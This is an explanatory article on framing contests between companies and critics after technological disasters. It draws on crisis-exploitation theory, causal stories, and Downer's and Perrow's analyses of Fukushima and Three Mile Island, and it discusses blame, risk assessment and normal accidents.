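# Framing contests between industry and advocates after technological disasters

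## What a framing contest is and what is fought over

A framing contest is a competition between rival accounts of an event, with each side trying to get its own accepted. Political scientists and sociologists use the term mainly for the aftermath of crises, when people do not yet agree on what happened or what should follow. After a technological disaster, the main parties are usually the company that built or ran the technology and the critics who want it changed, regulated or shut down. Such contests followed the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Since 2025 they have also followed deaths linked to chatbots and break-ins by AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code or using websites.

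In an invented accident, at two in the morning, a valve sticks open in a refrigerated warehouse in a port town, and ammonia escapes. An alarm sounds, and the night operator, who works for a contractor, silences it. Twenty minutes later a backup system closes the line. Fourteen neighbours go to hospital, and all are home by the next evening.

The company says the release was short and that its backup system stopped it. It says a contractor's employee broke a written procedure, nobody suffered lasting injury, and the company has since replaced the valve and dropped the contractor. A residents' group says the alarm had gone off falsely about forty times that month, so the operators silenced it out of habit. The group also says the same model of valve had already stuck at two of the company's other warehouses, and that managers who knew this had put off replacing it until the next budget year.

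Every statement in both accounts is true, but each account is a frame, which selects some of the facts and so implies a cause, a culprit and a remedy. If the operator's lapse caused the leak, the company only needs a new contractor. If the cause was a decision to run valves known to be bad for another year, the company has to make changes at every warehouse, and someone from outside may have to check that it does. When the company speaks first, the residents' version is a counterframe, a frame meant to replace one already in circulation.

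Framing in this sense need not be dishonest, since every account leaves out some facts. But people cannot frame an event however they like. Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform*, argue that framing contests shape the public's understanding of a crisis as much as material realities do, but they also note that during the coronavirus pandemic people had to adapt every frame as new evidence came in. If one of the fourteen neighbours had died, the company could not have kept to its first statement.

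### Three postures, two contests

The standard model comes from *Crisis exploitation* (2009), by the political scientists Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, who built it from 15 cases and wrote it mainly about governments. In their model, after an emergency, office-holders and their critics each try to escape blame, keep or gain political strength, and defend or advance the policies they favour. People take one of three postures towards the event. Some treat it as an unfortunate incident without wider consequences. Others see a serious threat that the community must meet together, which usually means standing behind the people and institutions in charge. A third group sees an opportunity to expose failure, assign blame and press for change.

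In the port town, the company takes the first posture. The mayor, who praises the fire brigade and says this is no time for recriminations, takes the second, and the residents' group takes the third. Treating an accident as an opportunity sounds cynical, and sometimes it is. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions*, allow that opposition politicians and interest groups may work to "discover" and inflate crises, and that governments may also seek out crises that add to their authority. But sincere critics take the same posture, because an accident is often the only time anyone will listen to them.

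Two contests then follow. The significance contest is over whether the event was minor or serious, and the causality contest is over whether it was an isolated incident or a symptom of something wider. If a company persuades people that the leak was minor, few of them will look for causes, and the second contest may never begin. Once the event counts as serious, the mayor and the residents agree about its significance but disagree about its cause. The mayor wants to protect the existing arrangements from the accident, while the residents think those arrangements produced it.

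In practice, disputes about cause and disputes about significance overlap. An accident whose fourteen patients are home by the next evening is a small event. If the cause turns out to be a third stuck valve at a third warehouse, with a fourth to be expected, the event is bigger, though the number of patients has not changed. Evidence about cause can therefore reopen an argument about significance that the company thought it had won. Three Mile Island fits this pattern in one respect. Boin and colleagues call it a near-accident, yet they class it as an "agenda-setting" crisis, one that exposes deficiencies in a policy field and gives advocates an opening. They credit it with that effect on American energy policy.

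Sometimes people stop arguing about the accident and argue about the response instead. Boin and colleagues count the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 among these cases, along with the Swedish government's slow reaction to the 2004 Asian tsunami. The Swedish prime minister and foreign minister made their position worse with clumsy attempts to deflect blame. A company can likewise lose the contest over a leak that was nobody's fault if it takes two hours to call the fire brigade.

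The model needs some care when applied to companies. Only a handful of the cases tabulated in the 2008 book concern technology or industry, among them the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the contaminated water supply of Walkerton in Canada. Boin and colleagues say they did not choose their cases as a sample from which to generalise. For a company, victims and campaigners take the place of a parliamentary opposition, and penalties come through courts, regulators, customers and investors rather than elections.

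### Why the place of the cause matters

Blaming an organisation for an accident means claiming that it could have acted otherwise. If the cause was outside its control, the claim fails, the remedy lies elsewhere, and the organisation has no reason to change. The accident also seems like something that could have happened to anyone. If the cause was within its control, somebody could have prevented the accident but did not, which can lead to dismissals, damages and new rules. If that cause is still there, so is the danger, and the public has a reason to keep following the matter.

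Boin and 't Hart find this division in the storylines that follow most crises. At one end, people attribute the crisis to outside factors such as the weather, foreign powers, markets, other agencies or dependence on someone else's technology, and stress that control was limited and that no one could have foreseen what happened. At the other end, people treat the crisis as a symptom of an underlying problem, which draws attention to those in charge and makes reform seem the logical response.

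Much then depends on where the line between inside and outside the company is drawn. In the ammonia case, the company has carefully drawn it to exclude the man who silenced the alarm, who worked for a contractor. An operator-error account, which puts the cause in the mistakes of the people running or using a system, protects managers even when the operator is on the payroll, because it places the cause inside the company but outside decisions about design, budgets and staffing. A system-failure account puts the cause in those decisions, or in regulation. Its supporters can grant that the operator made a mistake and ask why most people in his position, after forty false alarms, would have made it too.

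The dispute can also divide levels of a single organization. Boin and colleagues compare two findings an investigation might reach about neglected warnings. If the warnings never reached the top, blame falls on people lower in the hierarchy, but if those at the top received them and chose not to act, the aftermath can become a political crisis of its own.

Tracing a disaster to an inside cause usually exposes people to blame, but not when the cause is shared so widely that no one is singled out. When a committee of the US House of Representatives reported on Katrina in February 2006, it found a "national failure" at every level of government and beyond. Boin and colleagues suspect that this relieved any agency that had feared being singled out. Complexity can also be used to deflect blame. Boin and 't Hart cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are normal in some complex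 systems, in connection with both the plea that nobody could have seen the event coming and calls to abandon intrinsically dangerous industries.

### Four kinds of causal story

The political scientist Deborah Stone offered finer categories than "inside" and "outside". In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, first published in 1989, she argued that a bad condition becomes a public problem when people stop attributing it to fate and start attributing it to human action. Campaigners therefore have to tell a causal story, and their opponents have to tell a different one. Stone sorted these stories by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether somebody intended the result.

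| Story | Action on purpose? | Result intended? | The ammonia leak told this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No | Lightning struck the valve |
| Intention | Yes | Yes | Managers knew the valve would stick and accepted the injuries |
| Inadvertence | Yes | No | Engineers set the alarm to be very sensitive, for safety, and the false alarms taught operators to ignore it |
| Mechanical cause | No, something without a will of its own carried it out | Yes | The operator followed a checklist that told him to silence the alarm and wait |

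The stories differ in how much blame they carry. *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of a university textbook on public administration, gives the usual examples: floods and hurricanes for accident, and for intention, companies that chose profit over pollution control and cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm. The company would most like to establish accident, and its critics intention. Both are hard to prove, and both sides often fall back on inadvertence, the company because carelessness is better than malice and the critics because a court or a newspaper will want evidence of what managers intended.

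Mechanical cause matters a good deal when a machine did the harm. Stone defined it through things with no will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". It can protect people from blame, because the machine or the rulebook acted, but it can also direct blame to whoever wrote the program. The textbook's example is the false ballistic missile warning that Hawaii sent to residents and tourists in 2018. A person sent it by mistake, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system.

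### Frames that exist before the accident

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who studied public argument about nuclear power, found that the competing accounts of an event have a history that predates it. They described "interpretive packages", each made up of a central idea for making sense of an issue and the slogans, images, comparisons and moral appeals that bring the idea to mind. Several packages on one subject circulate at the same time, and a package survives by absorbing new events. In the "progress" package, nuclear power stood for a society's commitment to technological development and growth. A critical package, "public accountability", centred on companies that put profit first and answered to nobody, and in the "runaway" package the technology had escaped human control.

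The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet used these categories to trace the American debate in Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. In the 1950s and 1960s, people discussed nuclear energy almost entirely in terms of progress, with slogans such as "atoms for peace". That began to change in the 1970s. After Three Mile Island, accountability and runaway technology became the main frames, and *Time* magazine put an ominous picture of the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Nisbet says reporters then found more examples of faulty construction and bad management at plants across the country. He calls the shift permanent, but he also reports that from 2001 the Bush administration and the industry had some success promoting nuclear power as a route to energy independence, and later as a middle way on climate change.

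Critics of nuclear power had been arguing against it for decades before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis based partly on Gamson and Modigliani's method, identifies four packages that they used over 34 years, with names such as "Pandora's Box" and "Devil's Bargain". It concludes that this rhetoric has to be maintained and exists outside media coverage. An accident makes a counterframe that people have maintained suddenly look right, but it does not supply one by itself.

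### Who competes, and where

The company and the victims are the obvious contestants. According to Boin and 't Hart, after a crisis victims demand justice and punishment, watchdogs announce that nobody heeded the warnings they gave years ago, and journalists and opposition parties dramatise their indignation. Interest groups call for change while supporters of the status quo work to prevent it.

Regulators investigate the company, but a system-failure account may include their own inspections among the causes, so they can share the company's interest in a narrow explanation. Rival firms gain if customers think badly of one company but lose if customers think badly of the whole industry, so an account that blames a single bad operator suits them best. The parties also differ in resources. According to the Big Think post, a reporting project at American University found that companies and unions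 linked to the nuclear industry had spent more than $600 million on lobbying in about a decade.

Boin and colleagues list four forums: the mass media, official investigations, parliaments and the courts. Each has its own pace and its own standards for a good account. A magazine cover can fix an impression in a week, whereas an official inquiry can leave reputations in doubt for months or years. Incumbents who are used to getting their way lose much of their control once an event enters these forums, although they may regain some by referring the matter to an expert committee, which tends to make the issue less politically prominent. An account that works in one forum may fail in another. For example, a vivid story about greed may be good enough for a newspaper but fail in court because no document supports it.

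In all four forums the two sides part on the same four questions:

- How much harm did the event do? This is the significance contest, and it covers which harms to count (injuries, fear, damage that may appear years later) as well as how many.
- Whose doing was it? The candidates run from the person at the controls, through managers and designers, to the regulator, and a company does better the further down or out the answer lies.
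- Could anyone have foreseen it? After a shocking event, Boin and colleagues observe, investigators almost always find scattered and sometimes ambiguous warnings. Critics take these as proof of neglect. The company's reply is that warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, and that managers saw them mixed in with many others that came to nothing.
- Was it isolated or typical? The company points to the long record of nights on which nothing went wrong, and its critics have to explain that record. They point to the earlier valves, and the company has to explain those.

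## The companies' case that the accident was limited and has been corrected

A company's answers to these four questions usually form one argument. The company says that the harm was smaller than reported, that something particular to one site, contractor or user caused it, that the product and the rules were otherwise sound, and that engineers have found and fixed the fault. It concludes that nobody should judge the technology by this event. Defenders of nuclear power made this argument at length after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, collected many of their statements in *Disowning Fukushima* (2013) in order to criticise them.

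### The case in its holders' terms

The defenders' first argument was that radiation had killed few people, if any. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000, but Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, told reporters that month that as far as anyone knew radiation had killed nobody. Others compared reactors with coal. The American Lung Association estimated in 2004 that coal-fired power plants shorten 24,000 lives every year, while the usual estimate for Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, is about 4,000 deaths in total. If both figures are right, a country that replaces coal with reactors saves lives even if a reactor occasionally melts down. Downer (2014), in *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, objects that deaths per unit of electricity would be a fairer measure, because there are many more coal plants than reactors. He also notes that published estimates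 for Chernobyl run from 4,000 to 985,000 deaths, depending on what researchers assume about the radiation released and its effect on the body.

Defenders could attribute the accident to an extraordinary event. The earthquake had more than six times the energy that the plant's designers had allowed for, and a wave of about 49 feet swept away backup generators that stood 33 feet above the sea. Defenders could also blame failings specific to Japan, where the nuclear regulator answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had hidden breaches of the rules for years. They could cite the plant's age as well, since a newer plant nearby, Fukushima Daini, survived the same tsunami without a meltdown. George Monbiot, a *Guardian* columnist, wrote that using a 40-year-old plant as an argument against modern ones was like using the Hindenburg airship against modern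 air travel.

On this view, the accident revealed no fundamental problem with the rest of the industry. James Acton and Mark Hibbs, who catalogued the failures of TEPCO and its regulator for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that the accident was preventable and had not exposed "a previously unknown fatal flaw associated with nuclear power". The industry promised to address any weaknesses elsewhere. The European Union and the United States reviewed their reactors, and British plants received mobile pumps and generators for emergencies.

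Some of this framing was deliberate. The *Guardian* published e-mails in which a British civil servant wrote that officials needed to show that events in Japan were "all part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor". According to Downer, the e-mails also show reactor companies working closely with the government to play the accident down. But a company's motive does not make its argument false, and Downer grants that all of these arguments contain some truth.

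### The faulty thermometer

Downer wondered how nuclear experts keep their credibility after an accident they had said would not happen. Their assurances rest on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to calculate how often a whole reactor will fail. Before 2011, an often-cited result was one severe accident in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The physicist M. V. Ramana, whom Downer cites, puts the historical rate at about one serious meltdown in 3,000 reactor-years.

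The gap is unlikely to be due to bad luck. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years and had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the official figure were right, the expected number would be 0.15, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 2,000.

Anyone who still trusts the calculation needs a reason why these accidents do not count against it, and such a reason can be sound. Downer gives the example of an amateur scientist who boils water and reads 98 degrees Celsius on the thermometer. The scientist does not conclude that the textbooks are wrong about 100, because a faulty thermometer or impure water is far more likely. Any measurement tests the theory and the equipment together, so when a result does not match the theory, someone has to decide which is at fault.

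The amateur can check his excuse by putting the thermometer in melting ice, where it should read zero, or by borrowing another. But if he gets 98 with a second thermometer and then a third, and calls each one faulty because it did not read 100, no reading could change his mind. An excuse for a failed safety assessment should likewise be checked for evidence other than the accident itself. Downer found four such excuses in accounts of Fukushima, and each of them sometimes passes this check.

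Downer uses the term "interpretive defence" for the claim that the assessment did not fail. This defence is sound when the plant did what its designers promised. Reactors have containment structures because designers expect some faults, so a fault that stays inside does not prove them wrong. Similarly, the owners of the ammonia warehouse could fairly say that their backup system worked. After Fukushima the American Nuclear Society went further and suggested that one could consider the plant a "success", given a natural disaster on a scale that its original designers had not considered. Downer accepts that builders did their job if they met the design basis, which is the set of conditions a plant must withstand. But choosing the design basis is part of the assessment. A flood that destroys a plant will nearly always be bigger than the flood it was built for, so if floods of that size do not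 count, almost no flood can show that the assessors were wrong.

The relevance defence is the claim that one plant's failed risk assessment has no bearing on the assessments of others. It is a good argument if the plants really differ and somebody had identified the difference as a weakness beforehand. Assessors had calculated higher risks for older reactors, though never high enough to justify much public concern. However, Fukushima's reactors were an American design, the General Electric Mark 1, which 23 plants in the United States still used when Downer wrote. Regulators had repeatedly reassessed and approved the design with updated methods. Japan also had a first-class reputation for engineering until the accident.

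The relevance defence, that an accident at one plant has little bearing on others, also has a history. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in the Soviet type of reactor used at Chernobyl. After Chernobyl melted down in 1986, many Western officials called it a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one. After Fukushima, commentators blamed Japanese institutions. Every plant has unusual features, so experts who look for them only after a failure will always find some.

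The compliance defence is that the calculation was right but people broke the rules. Assessors always assume proper maintenance and handling, so this defence is reasonable when the breach was rare and the owner could have prevented it. (An AI company that blames a user for misusing its chatbot is making the same argument.) But people break rules in every organisation, and Downer argues that assessors who ignore this are making the same sort of mistake as those who miscalculate how often earthquakes happen. The mistake matters most when the promised risk is tiny. If a reactor would melt down once in a million years with everyone obeying every rule, but human lapses would cause a meltdown once in 10,000 years, the true risk is about a hundred times what the assessors promised, even though each lapse looks exceptional when it happens. Showing that Fukushima was preventable does not answer this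 objection. Downer points out that any particular crime is preventable too, yet nobody concludes that crime can be abolished.

With the redemption defence, experts admit the error and say they have corrected it. Downer writes that flying became safe this way, as engineers learned from thousands of accidents over billions of flights, and that the record now shows the learning worked. Reactor accidents are too rare and too destructive to provide that kind of proof, and improving tsunami estimates does not reveal how many other errors remain. One can at least check whether the promised corrections were made, and the American record was mixed. In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued "immediately effective" orders that gave plants until the end of 2016 to comply. A month earlier, over its chairman's dissent, it had licensed two new reactors in Georgia with no binding commitment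 to adopt changes arising from its work on Fukushima.

Any of the four arguments can be true of a particular accident, but not all of them can be true of the same one, since nobody can correct an assessment that was not wrong. Accounts of Fukushima still mixed them freely, and anyone willing to switch between them can explain away any accident. Downer therefore wants people to judge the assessments by the full record of accidents.

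### An engineer's reply

*Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (Collins, 2022), an essay written in 2015 and later published on a blog, answers Downer point by point. Collins, who says he spent his full working life in the industry, mainly objects that Downer's criticism isn't specific to nuclear power, because every structure that fails proves its designers' assessment wrong. The United States has recorded 1,645 dam failures since 1848. In 1975 the Banqiao dam and others in the Chinese province of Henan collapsed, killing an estimated 230,000 people, and the Chinese rebuilt Banqiao. Nobody accuses dam engineers of disowning the collapse. Engineers in every field investigate a failure, improve the design and carry on, and Collins thinks it unfair to list the investigation and the improvement as excuses. He thinks the public's willingness to forgive dams but not reactors needs explaining.

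He also concedes that meltdowns have happened more than a hundred times as often as designers claim for new reactors, and that nobody can calculate a risk as small as one in a million per year, because nobody can list every way a reactor might fail. He dismisses the appeal to the design basis as "just semantics". He defends the calculations for the more modest purpose of finding weak points and deciding, say, how many pumps a plant needs. If the industry has presented them as certainties, he says, the public is also to blame, because a bridge designer can only say yes when reporters ask whether a new bridge is safe.

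The dam failures refute Downer's claim that public decisions about dams assume a negligible chance of catastrophic failure. But they also suggest a reason to treat reactors differently. After 1,645 failures, people can count how often dams fail, whereas the nuclear industry asked them to trust a calculation that Collins himself thinks nobody can make. Defenders of reactors who accept this can no longer say that meltdowns will not happen. They can still argue that meltdowns will be rare and that doing without reactors would be worse, since, as Collins insists, one can judge a risk only against its benefits.

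### What overreaction costs

Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuel instead, and by the end of 2014 household electricity prices had risen 38% in the Tokyo region but only 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power to replace.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used these regional differences to estimate how many deaths the higher prices caused. They took monthly data for 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Households cut their electricity use by about 3% for every 10% rise in price, and by more in winter. Each extra hour below freezing raised a city's death rate by about 0.03%, and a 10% rise in price added about another 0.01%. At milder temperatures they found no significant effect of price, as one would expect if people were dying because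 they heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. The 21 cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean over 4,500 deaths, compared with 130 projected deaths from the accident's radiation.

World Nuclear News reported the finding to industry readers under the headline *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* (2019). The economists had put it nearly as strongly in an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), suggesting that the closures had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That comparison depends on which deaths are counted. In a later research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) included 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, which brings the total from radiation and evacuation to 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths attributed to the closures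 in the cities. The closures have the higher toll only with the national figure, which assumes that smaller towns, with different winters and heating, responded as the big cities did. However, the estimate for the closures may be too low, because prices stayed high after 2014 and it leaves out deaths from the extra smoke.

A critic of the industry can accept these numbers but disagree with the conclusion. Since high prices caused the deaths, the government could have subsidised winter heating and kept the reactors shut. And if people demanded closure because companies had promised them that meltdowns would not happen, some of the deaths should be attributed to the accident.

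The closures may also have prevented another accident. Japan had 54 reactors, and at Ramana's rate of one meltdown in 3,000 reactor-years, running all of them for four years would carry about a 7% chance of another. If it killed as many people as Fukushima did, including deaths from the evacuation, the expected toll would be around 100, far below 1,280. So even at the accident rate that critics cite, the closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented. Japan's earthquakes may make its reactors riskier than average, but at a 7% chance, a second accident would have to kill about 18,000 people for the expected toll to reach 1,280.

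The costs also support this view. The Japanese government had allocated over 8 trillion yen to the clean-up by November 2013, not counting the dismantling of the reactors, and Collins too calls Fukushima a huge financial catastrophe. But replacing the lost nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or more than 12 trillion over the four years.

These sums assume that the next accident would resemble the last one. Downer thinks the clearest lesson of Fukushima is how much worse it could have been. In March 2011, Japanese leaders considered whether they might have to evacuate Tokyo. An accident that emptied a city of that size could outweigh everything in the calculation above, and neither Downer nor Collins believes anyone can work out how likely it is.

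## The advocates' case that the system failed

Critics who blame the system are mostly worried about the next accident. The owners of the ammonia warehouse dropped a contractor, but whoever takes over the night shift will hear the same false alarms. All workers make mistakes, at a fairly steady rate. Whether a mistake hurts anyone depends on conditions such as the design of the controls, the information workers have and their training. An account that blames operator error can therefore be accurate and still leave the neighbours in danger, because someone else will probably make the same mistake if the company doesn't change those conditions.

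One can sometimes test this argument. If the conditions caused the mistake, other people working under them should make it too, but most of them shouldn't if the cause was one careless crew. The accident at Three Mile Island allows a rough test because another crew had faced much the same situation eighteen months earlier.

### The reactor at Three Mile Island

Pumps at the Pennsylvania plant pushed water through the hot reactor core and on to steam generators, where it gave up its heat. High pressure kept the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam above it, kept the pressure steady.

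At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. Pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a chronology on the website of the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, explains why nobody noticed. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

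Emergency pumps had started to replace the lost water. The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer. The reactor vessel had no water gauge because it was always full in normal running. But the pressure had fallen so far that water was turning to steam in the core, and the pressurizer level rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and feared filling the pressurizer completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency water.

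After that, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the system was losing more than 800 gallons a minute and taking in only 50. Three Mile Island Alert's chronology implies a slower average loss, about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, but that was still over a third of what the system held. The main cooling pumps began to vibrate, and the operators turned them off as well. The core overheated, and over half of it melted.

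People could tell the same events in two ways:

| What happened | As operator error | As system failure |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve stayed open | The operators didn't notice and didn't close the backup valve | The light showed the command to the valve, not the valve's position |
| The operators cut the emergency water | They starved the core of coolant | They had learned to avoid a full pressurizer, and no gauge showed the water over the core |
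| They read a temperature as 230 degrees when the computer had recorded 285 | They misread a display | The printout with the higher figure came about an hour late |
| Two valves stayed closed after a routine test | Somebody forgot to reopen them | The plant had one or two thousand valves, and lights often showed only the position of the switch |

Both versions are accurate, and both sides agree that the accident would have stayed small if the operators had left the emergency pumps on. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, rested its case on this point. But it doesn't follow that better operators would have left them on. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes a similar event in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor. The same kind of valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the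 emergency water. Davis-Besse was running at about 9% of capacity, and the crew found the valve before the core was damaged.

Two crews at different plants had made the same mistake, so it is hard to attribute to the personal failings of one crew. Some of the manufacturer's experts shared the operators' fear of a full pressurizer. After Davis-Besse, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo asking the company to warn every plant not to cut the water too early. Colleagues delayed the warning because they thought keeping the pumps on might fill the pressurizer, and the company sent it only after Three Mile Island. Some months later the staff of another plant followed the new instructions, which turned out to be dangerous there, and engineers changed them back to something close to the old ones.

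Perrow calls most such operator mistakes "retrospective errors". Operators often depart from procedure, and if nothing goes wrong nobody records it. After an accident, investigators go through every decision and find the ones that broke a rule. Some supporters of nuclear power also looked beyond operator error. The American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident* names poor instruments and poor emergency training as root causes, and *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, defends the operators on the grounds that they followed their training.

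Operators still tend to take the blame first. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who used Three Mile Island as one of her cases, called this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, despite having had only limited control over the machine.

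A 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, fits the term. Uber's self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. She had been looking away from the road, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had given her the job of watching a system in which she rarely had to step in, and people do that kind of work badly.

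### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow, an organisational sociologist, started from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail occasionally. Engineers therefore add backups and alarms, which can handle most failures when they happen one at a time. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures at Three Mile Island, any of which the staff could easily have handled if it had occurred alone.

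Small failures become dangerous when they combine unexpectedly. Perrow calls a system interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see. One component may serve two purposes, so that its failure disables both. Staff may have to work out what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which lets problems spread between stages that seem separate. An assembly line, by contrast, is a linear system, in which a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

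Complexity can lead to disaster when a system is also what Perrow calls tightly coupled. In such a system, steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order with little to spare, so one failure sets off others before anyone can step in. The steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design, for example, could boil dry in two or three minutes, while those in some rival designs took 15 or 30. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the class can wait.

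He put the two properties on a chart, with these among his examples:

| | Linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, staff can't understand what is happening and have no time to find out. Perrow didn't think better management could fully solve this. Tight coupling requires quick orders from managers who can see the whole system, but complexity requires freedom for the staff who can see the odd details, and an organisation can't easily have both. He concluded that such systems will eventually have an accident, however rarely, so he called these accidents "normal". He thought society should redesign, shrink or give up any system whose accidents could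 kill hundreds of people at once.

Backup safety devices can add less protection than expected because a single cause may disable both the main device and its backup. If two pumps each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a fire or a bad batch of seals, the chance is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. A backup also gives operators more to understand and can lead managers to take more risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets. The second ring had helped persuade officials that a launch in cold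 weather was safe, but it failed along with the first.

Safety devices sometimes contribute to accidents. At Three Mile Island, the utility had recently installed the misleading light after an earlier failure of the valve. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow adds the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

### Inevitable or negligent

Critics of a company often say both that the accident was bound to happen and that the company was negligent. These claims can conflict. If no amount of care would have prevented an accident, the company did nothing wrong by failing to prevent it. Perrow accepts this, and writes in the encyclopedia entry that nobody did anything seriously wrong in a pure system accident, including the managers and designers.

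Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran Three Mile Island, came close to using this defence. It made a film that, according to Time's *Human error is to blame* (1979), attributed the accident to "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures", an explanation the utility's critics could also have given. Meanwhile, NRC investigators were blaming human error for the worst of the accident.

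Perrow expected owners to avoid calling any accident normal, because that would mean admitting there would be more. They would rather call it unique, like the collapse of a building in a giant earthquake, or "discrete", meaning a single fault that they have since fixed. This is probably true of a company that wants to keep its plant open. But a company that has already closed the plant and is defending itself in court has little to lose by saying the accident was inevitable. Perrow's remedy was to make owners bear the cost of accidents in advance. For example, he suggested that every propane truck in a city should carry enough insurance to pay for a few blown-up buildings. If owners must pay whether or not they were careless, they can't avoid paying by calling an accident inevitable.

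Blaming negligence has the opposite drawback for critics, since it can excuse the technology. If bad management caused the accident, good management can prevent the next one, and every other company in the industry will say that it is well managed. Much of Perrow's own evidence supports the management explanation. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, classes Chernobyl, Fukushima, the Bhopal gas leak, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico as management failures that complexity and coupling made worse. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Two occurred in the next three decades, but he classed neither as a normal accident, so they are weak evidence for his theory.

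Both claims can still be true, because a company can be negligent in one accident even if accidents are inevitable across a whole class of systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly run reactor melts down once in 1,000 years and a well-run one once in 10,000. If a badly run reactor melts down, there is a 90% chance that good management would have prevented it, so it is fair to blame the company. But 400 well-run reactors would still have a meltdown every 25 years on average. Critics who want damages have to show that better management would have helped, while those who want the reactors closed have to show that even the best management would leave too much risk. That is much harder, and evidence about one badly run company is barely relevant to it.

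### Warnings that nobody acted on

Three Mile Island, the best example for Perrow's theory of normal accidents, may not have been one. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that management failures readily explain it, especially failures to pass on information. He adds that Perrow's theory came from a wish to avoid blaming front-line operators, and that a management explanation does this equally well.

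Perrow's article contains a good deal of evidence for Hopkins. The relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants, and the memo about Davis-Besse described almost exactly what the operators would do wrong. One engineer finally asked a manager about the memo at the water cooler, got a reply along the lines of "no problem", and couldn't tell which problem he meant. Perrow, like the companies, answers that warnings stand out only after an accident, and he notes that utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety events every year. He also thinks poorly maintained equipment is ordinary in complex industries. Ammonia plants, for example, averaged a fire every 11 months.

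That answer works better for the 2,000 reports than for the memo. Engineers had singled out the memo's warning before the accident and kept asking for a decision on it. There was real disagreement about what to tell the plants, as the later trouble with the new instructions shows, but the managers could have settled it and never did.

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described this sort of failure before Perrow. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), based on official reports into British accidents, he argued that disasters have an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which people disregard mounting warning signs because they don't fit what everyone believes about the danger. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 116 children and 28 adults. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger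 to the school three years earlier. Turner noticed that organisations are especially quick to dismiss complaints from outsiders, whom they assume to know less.

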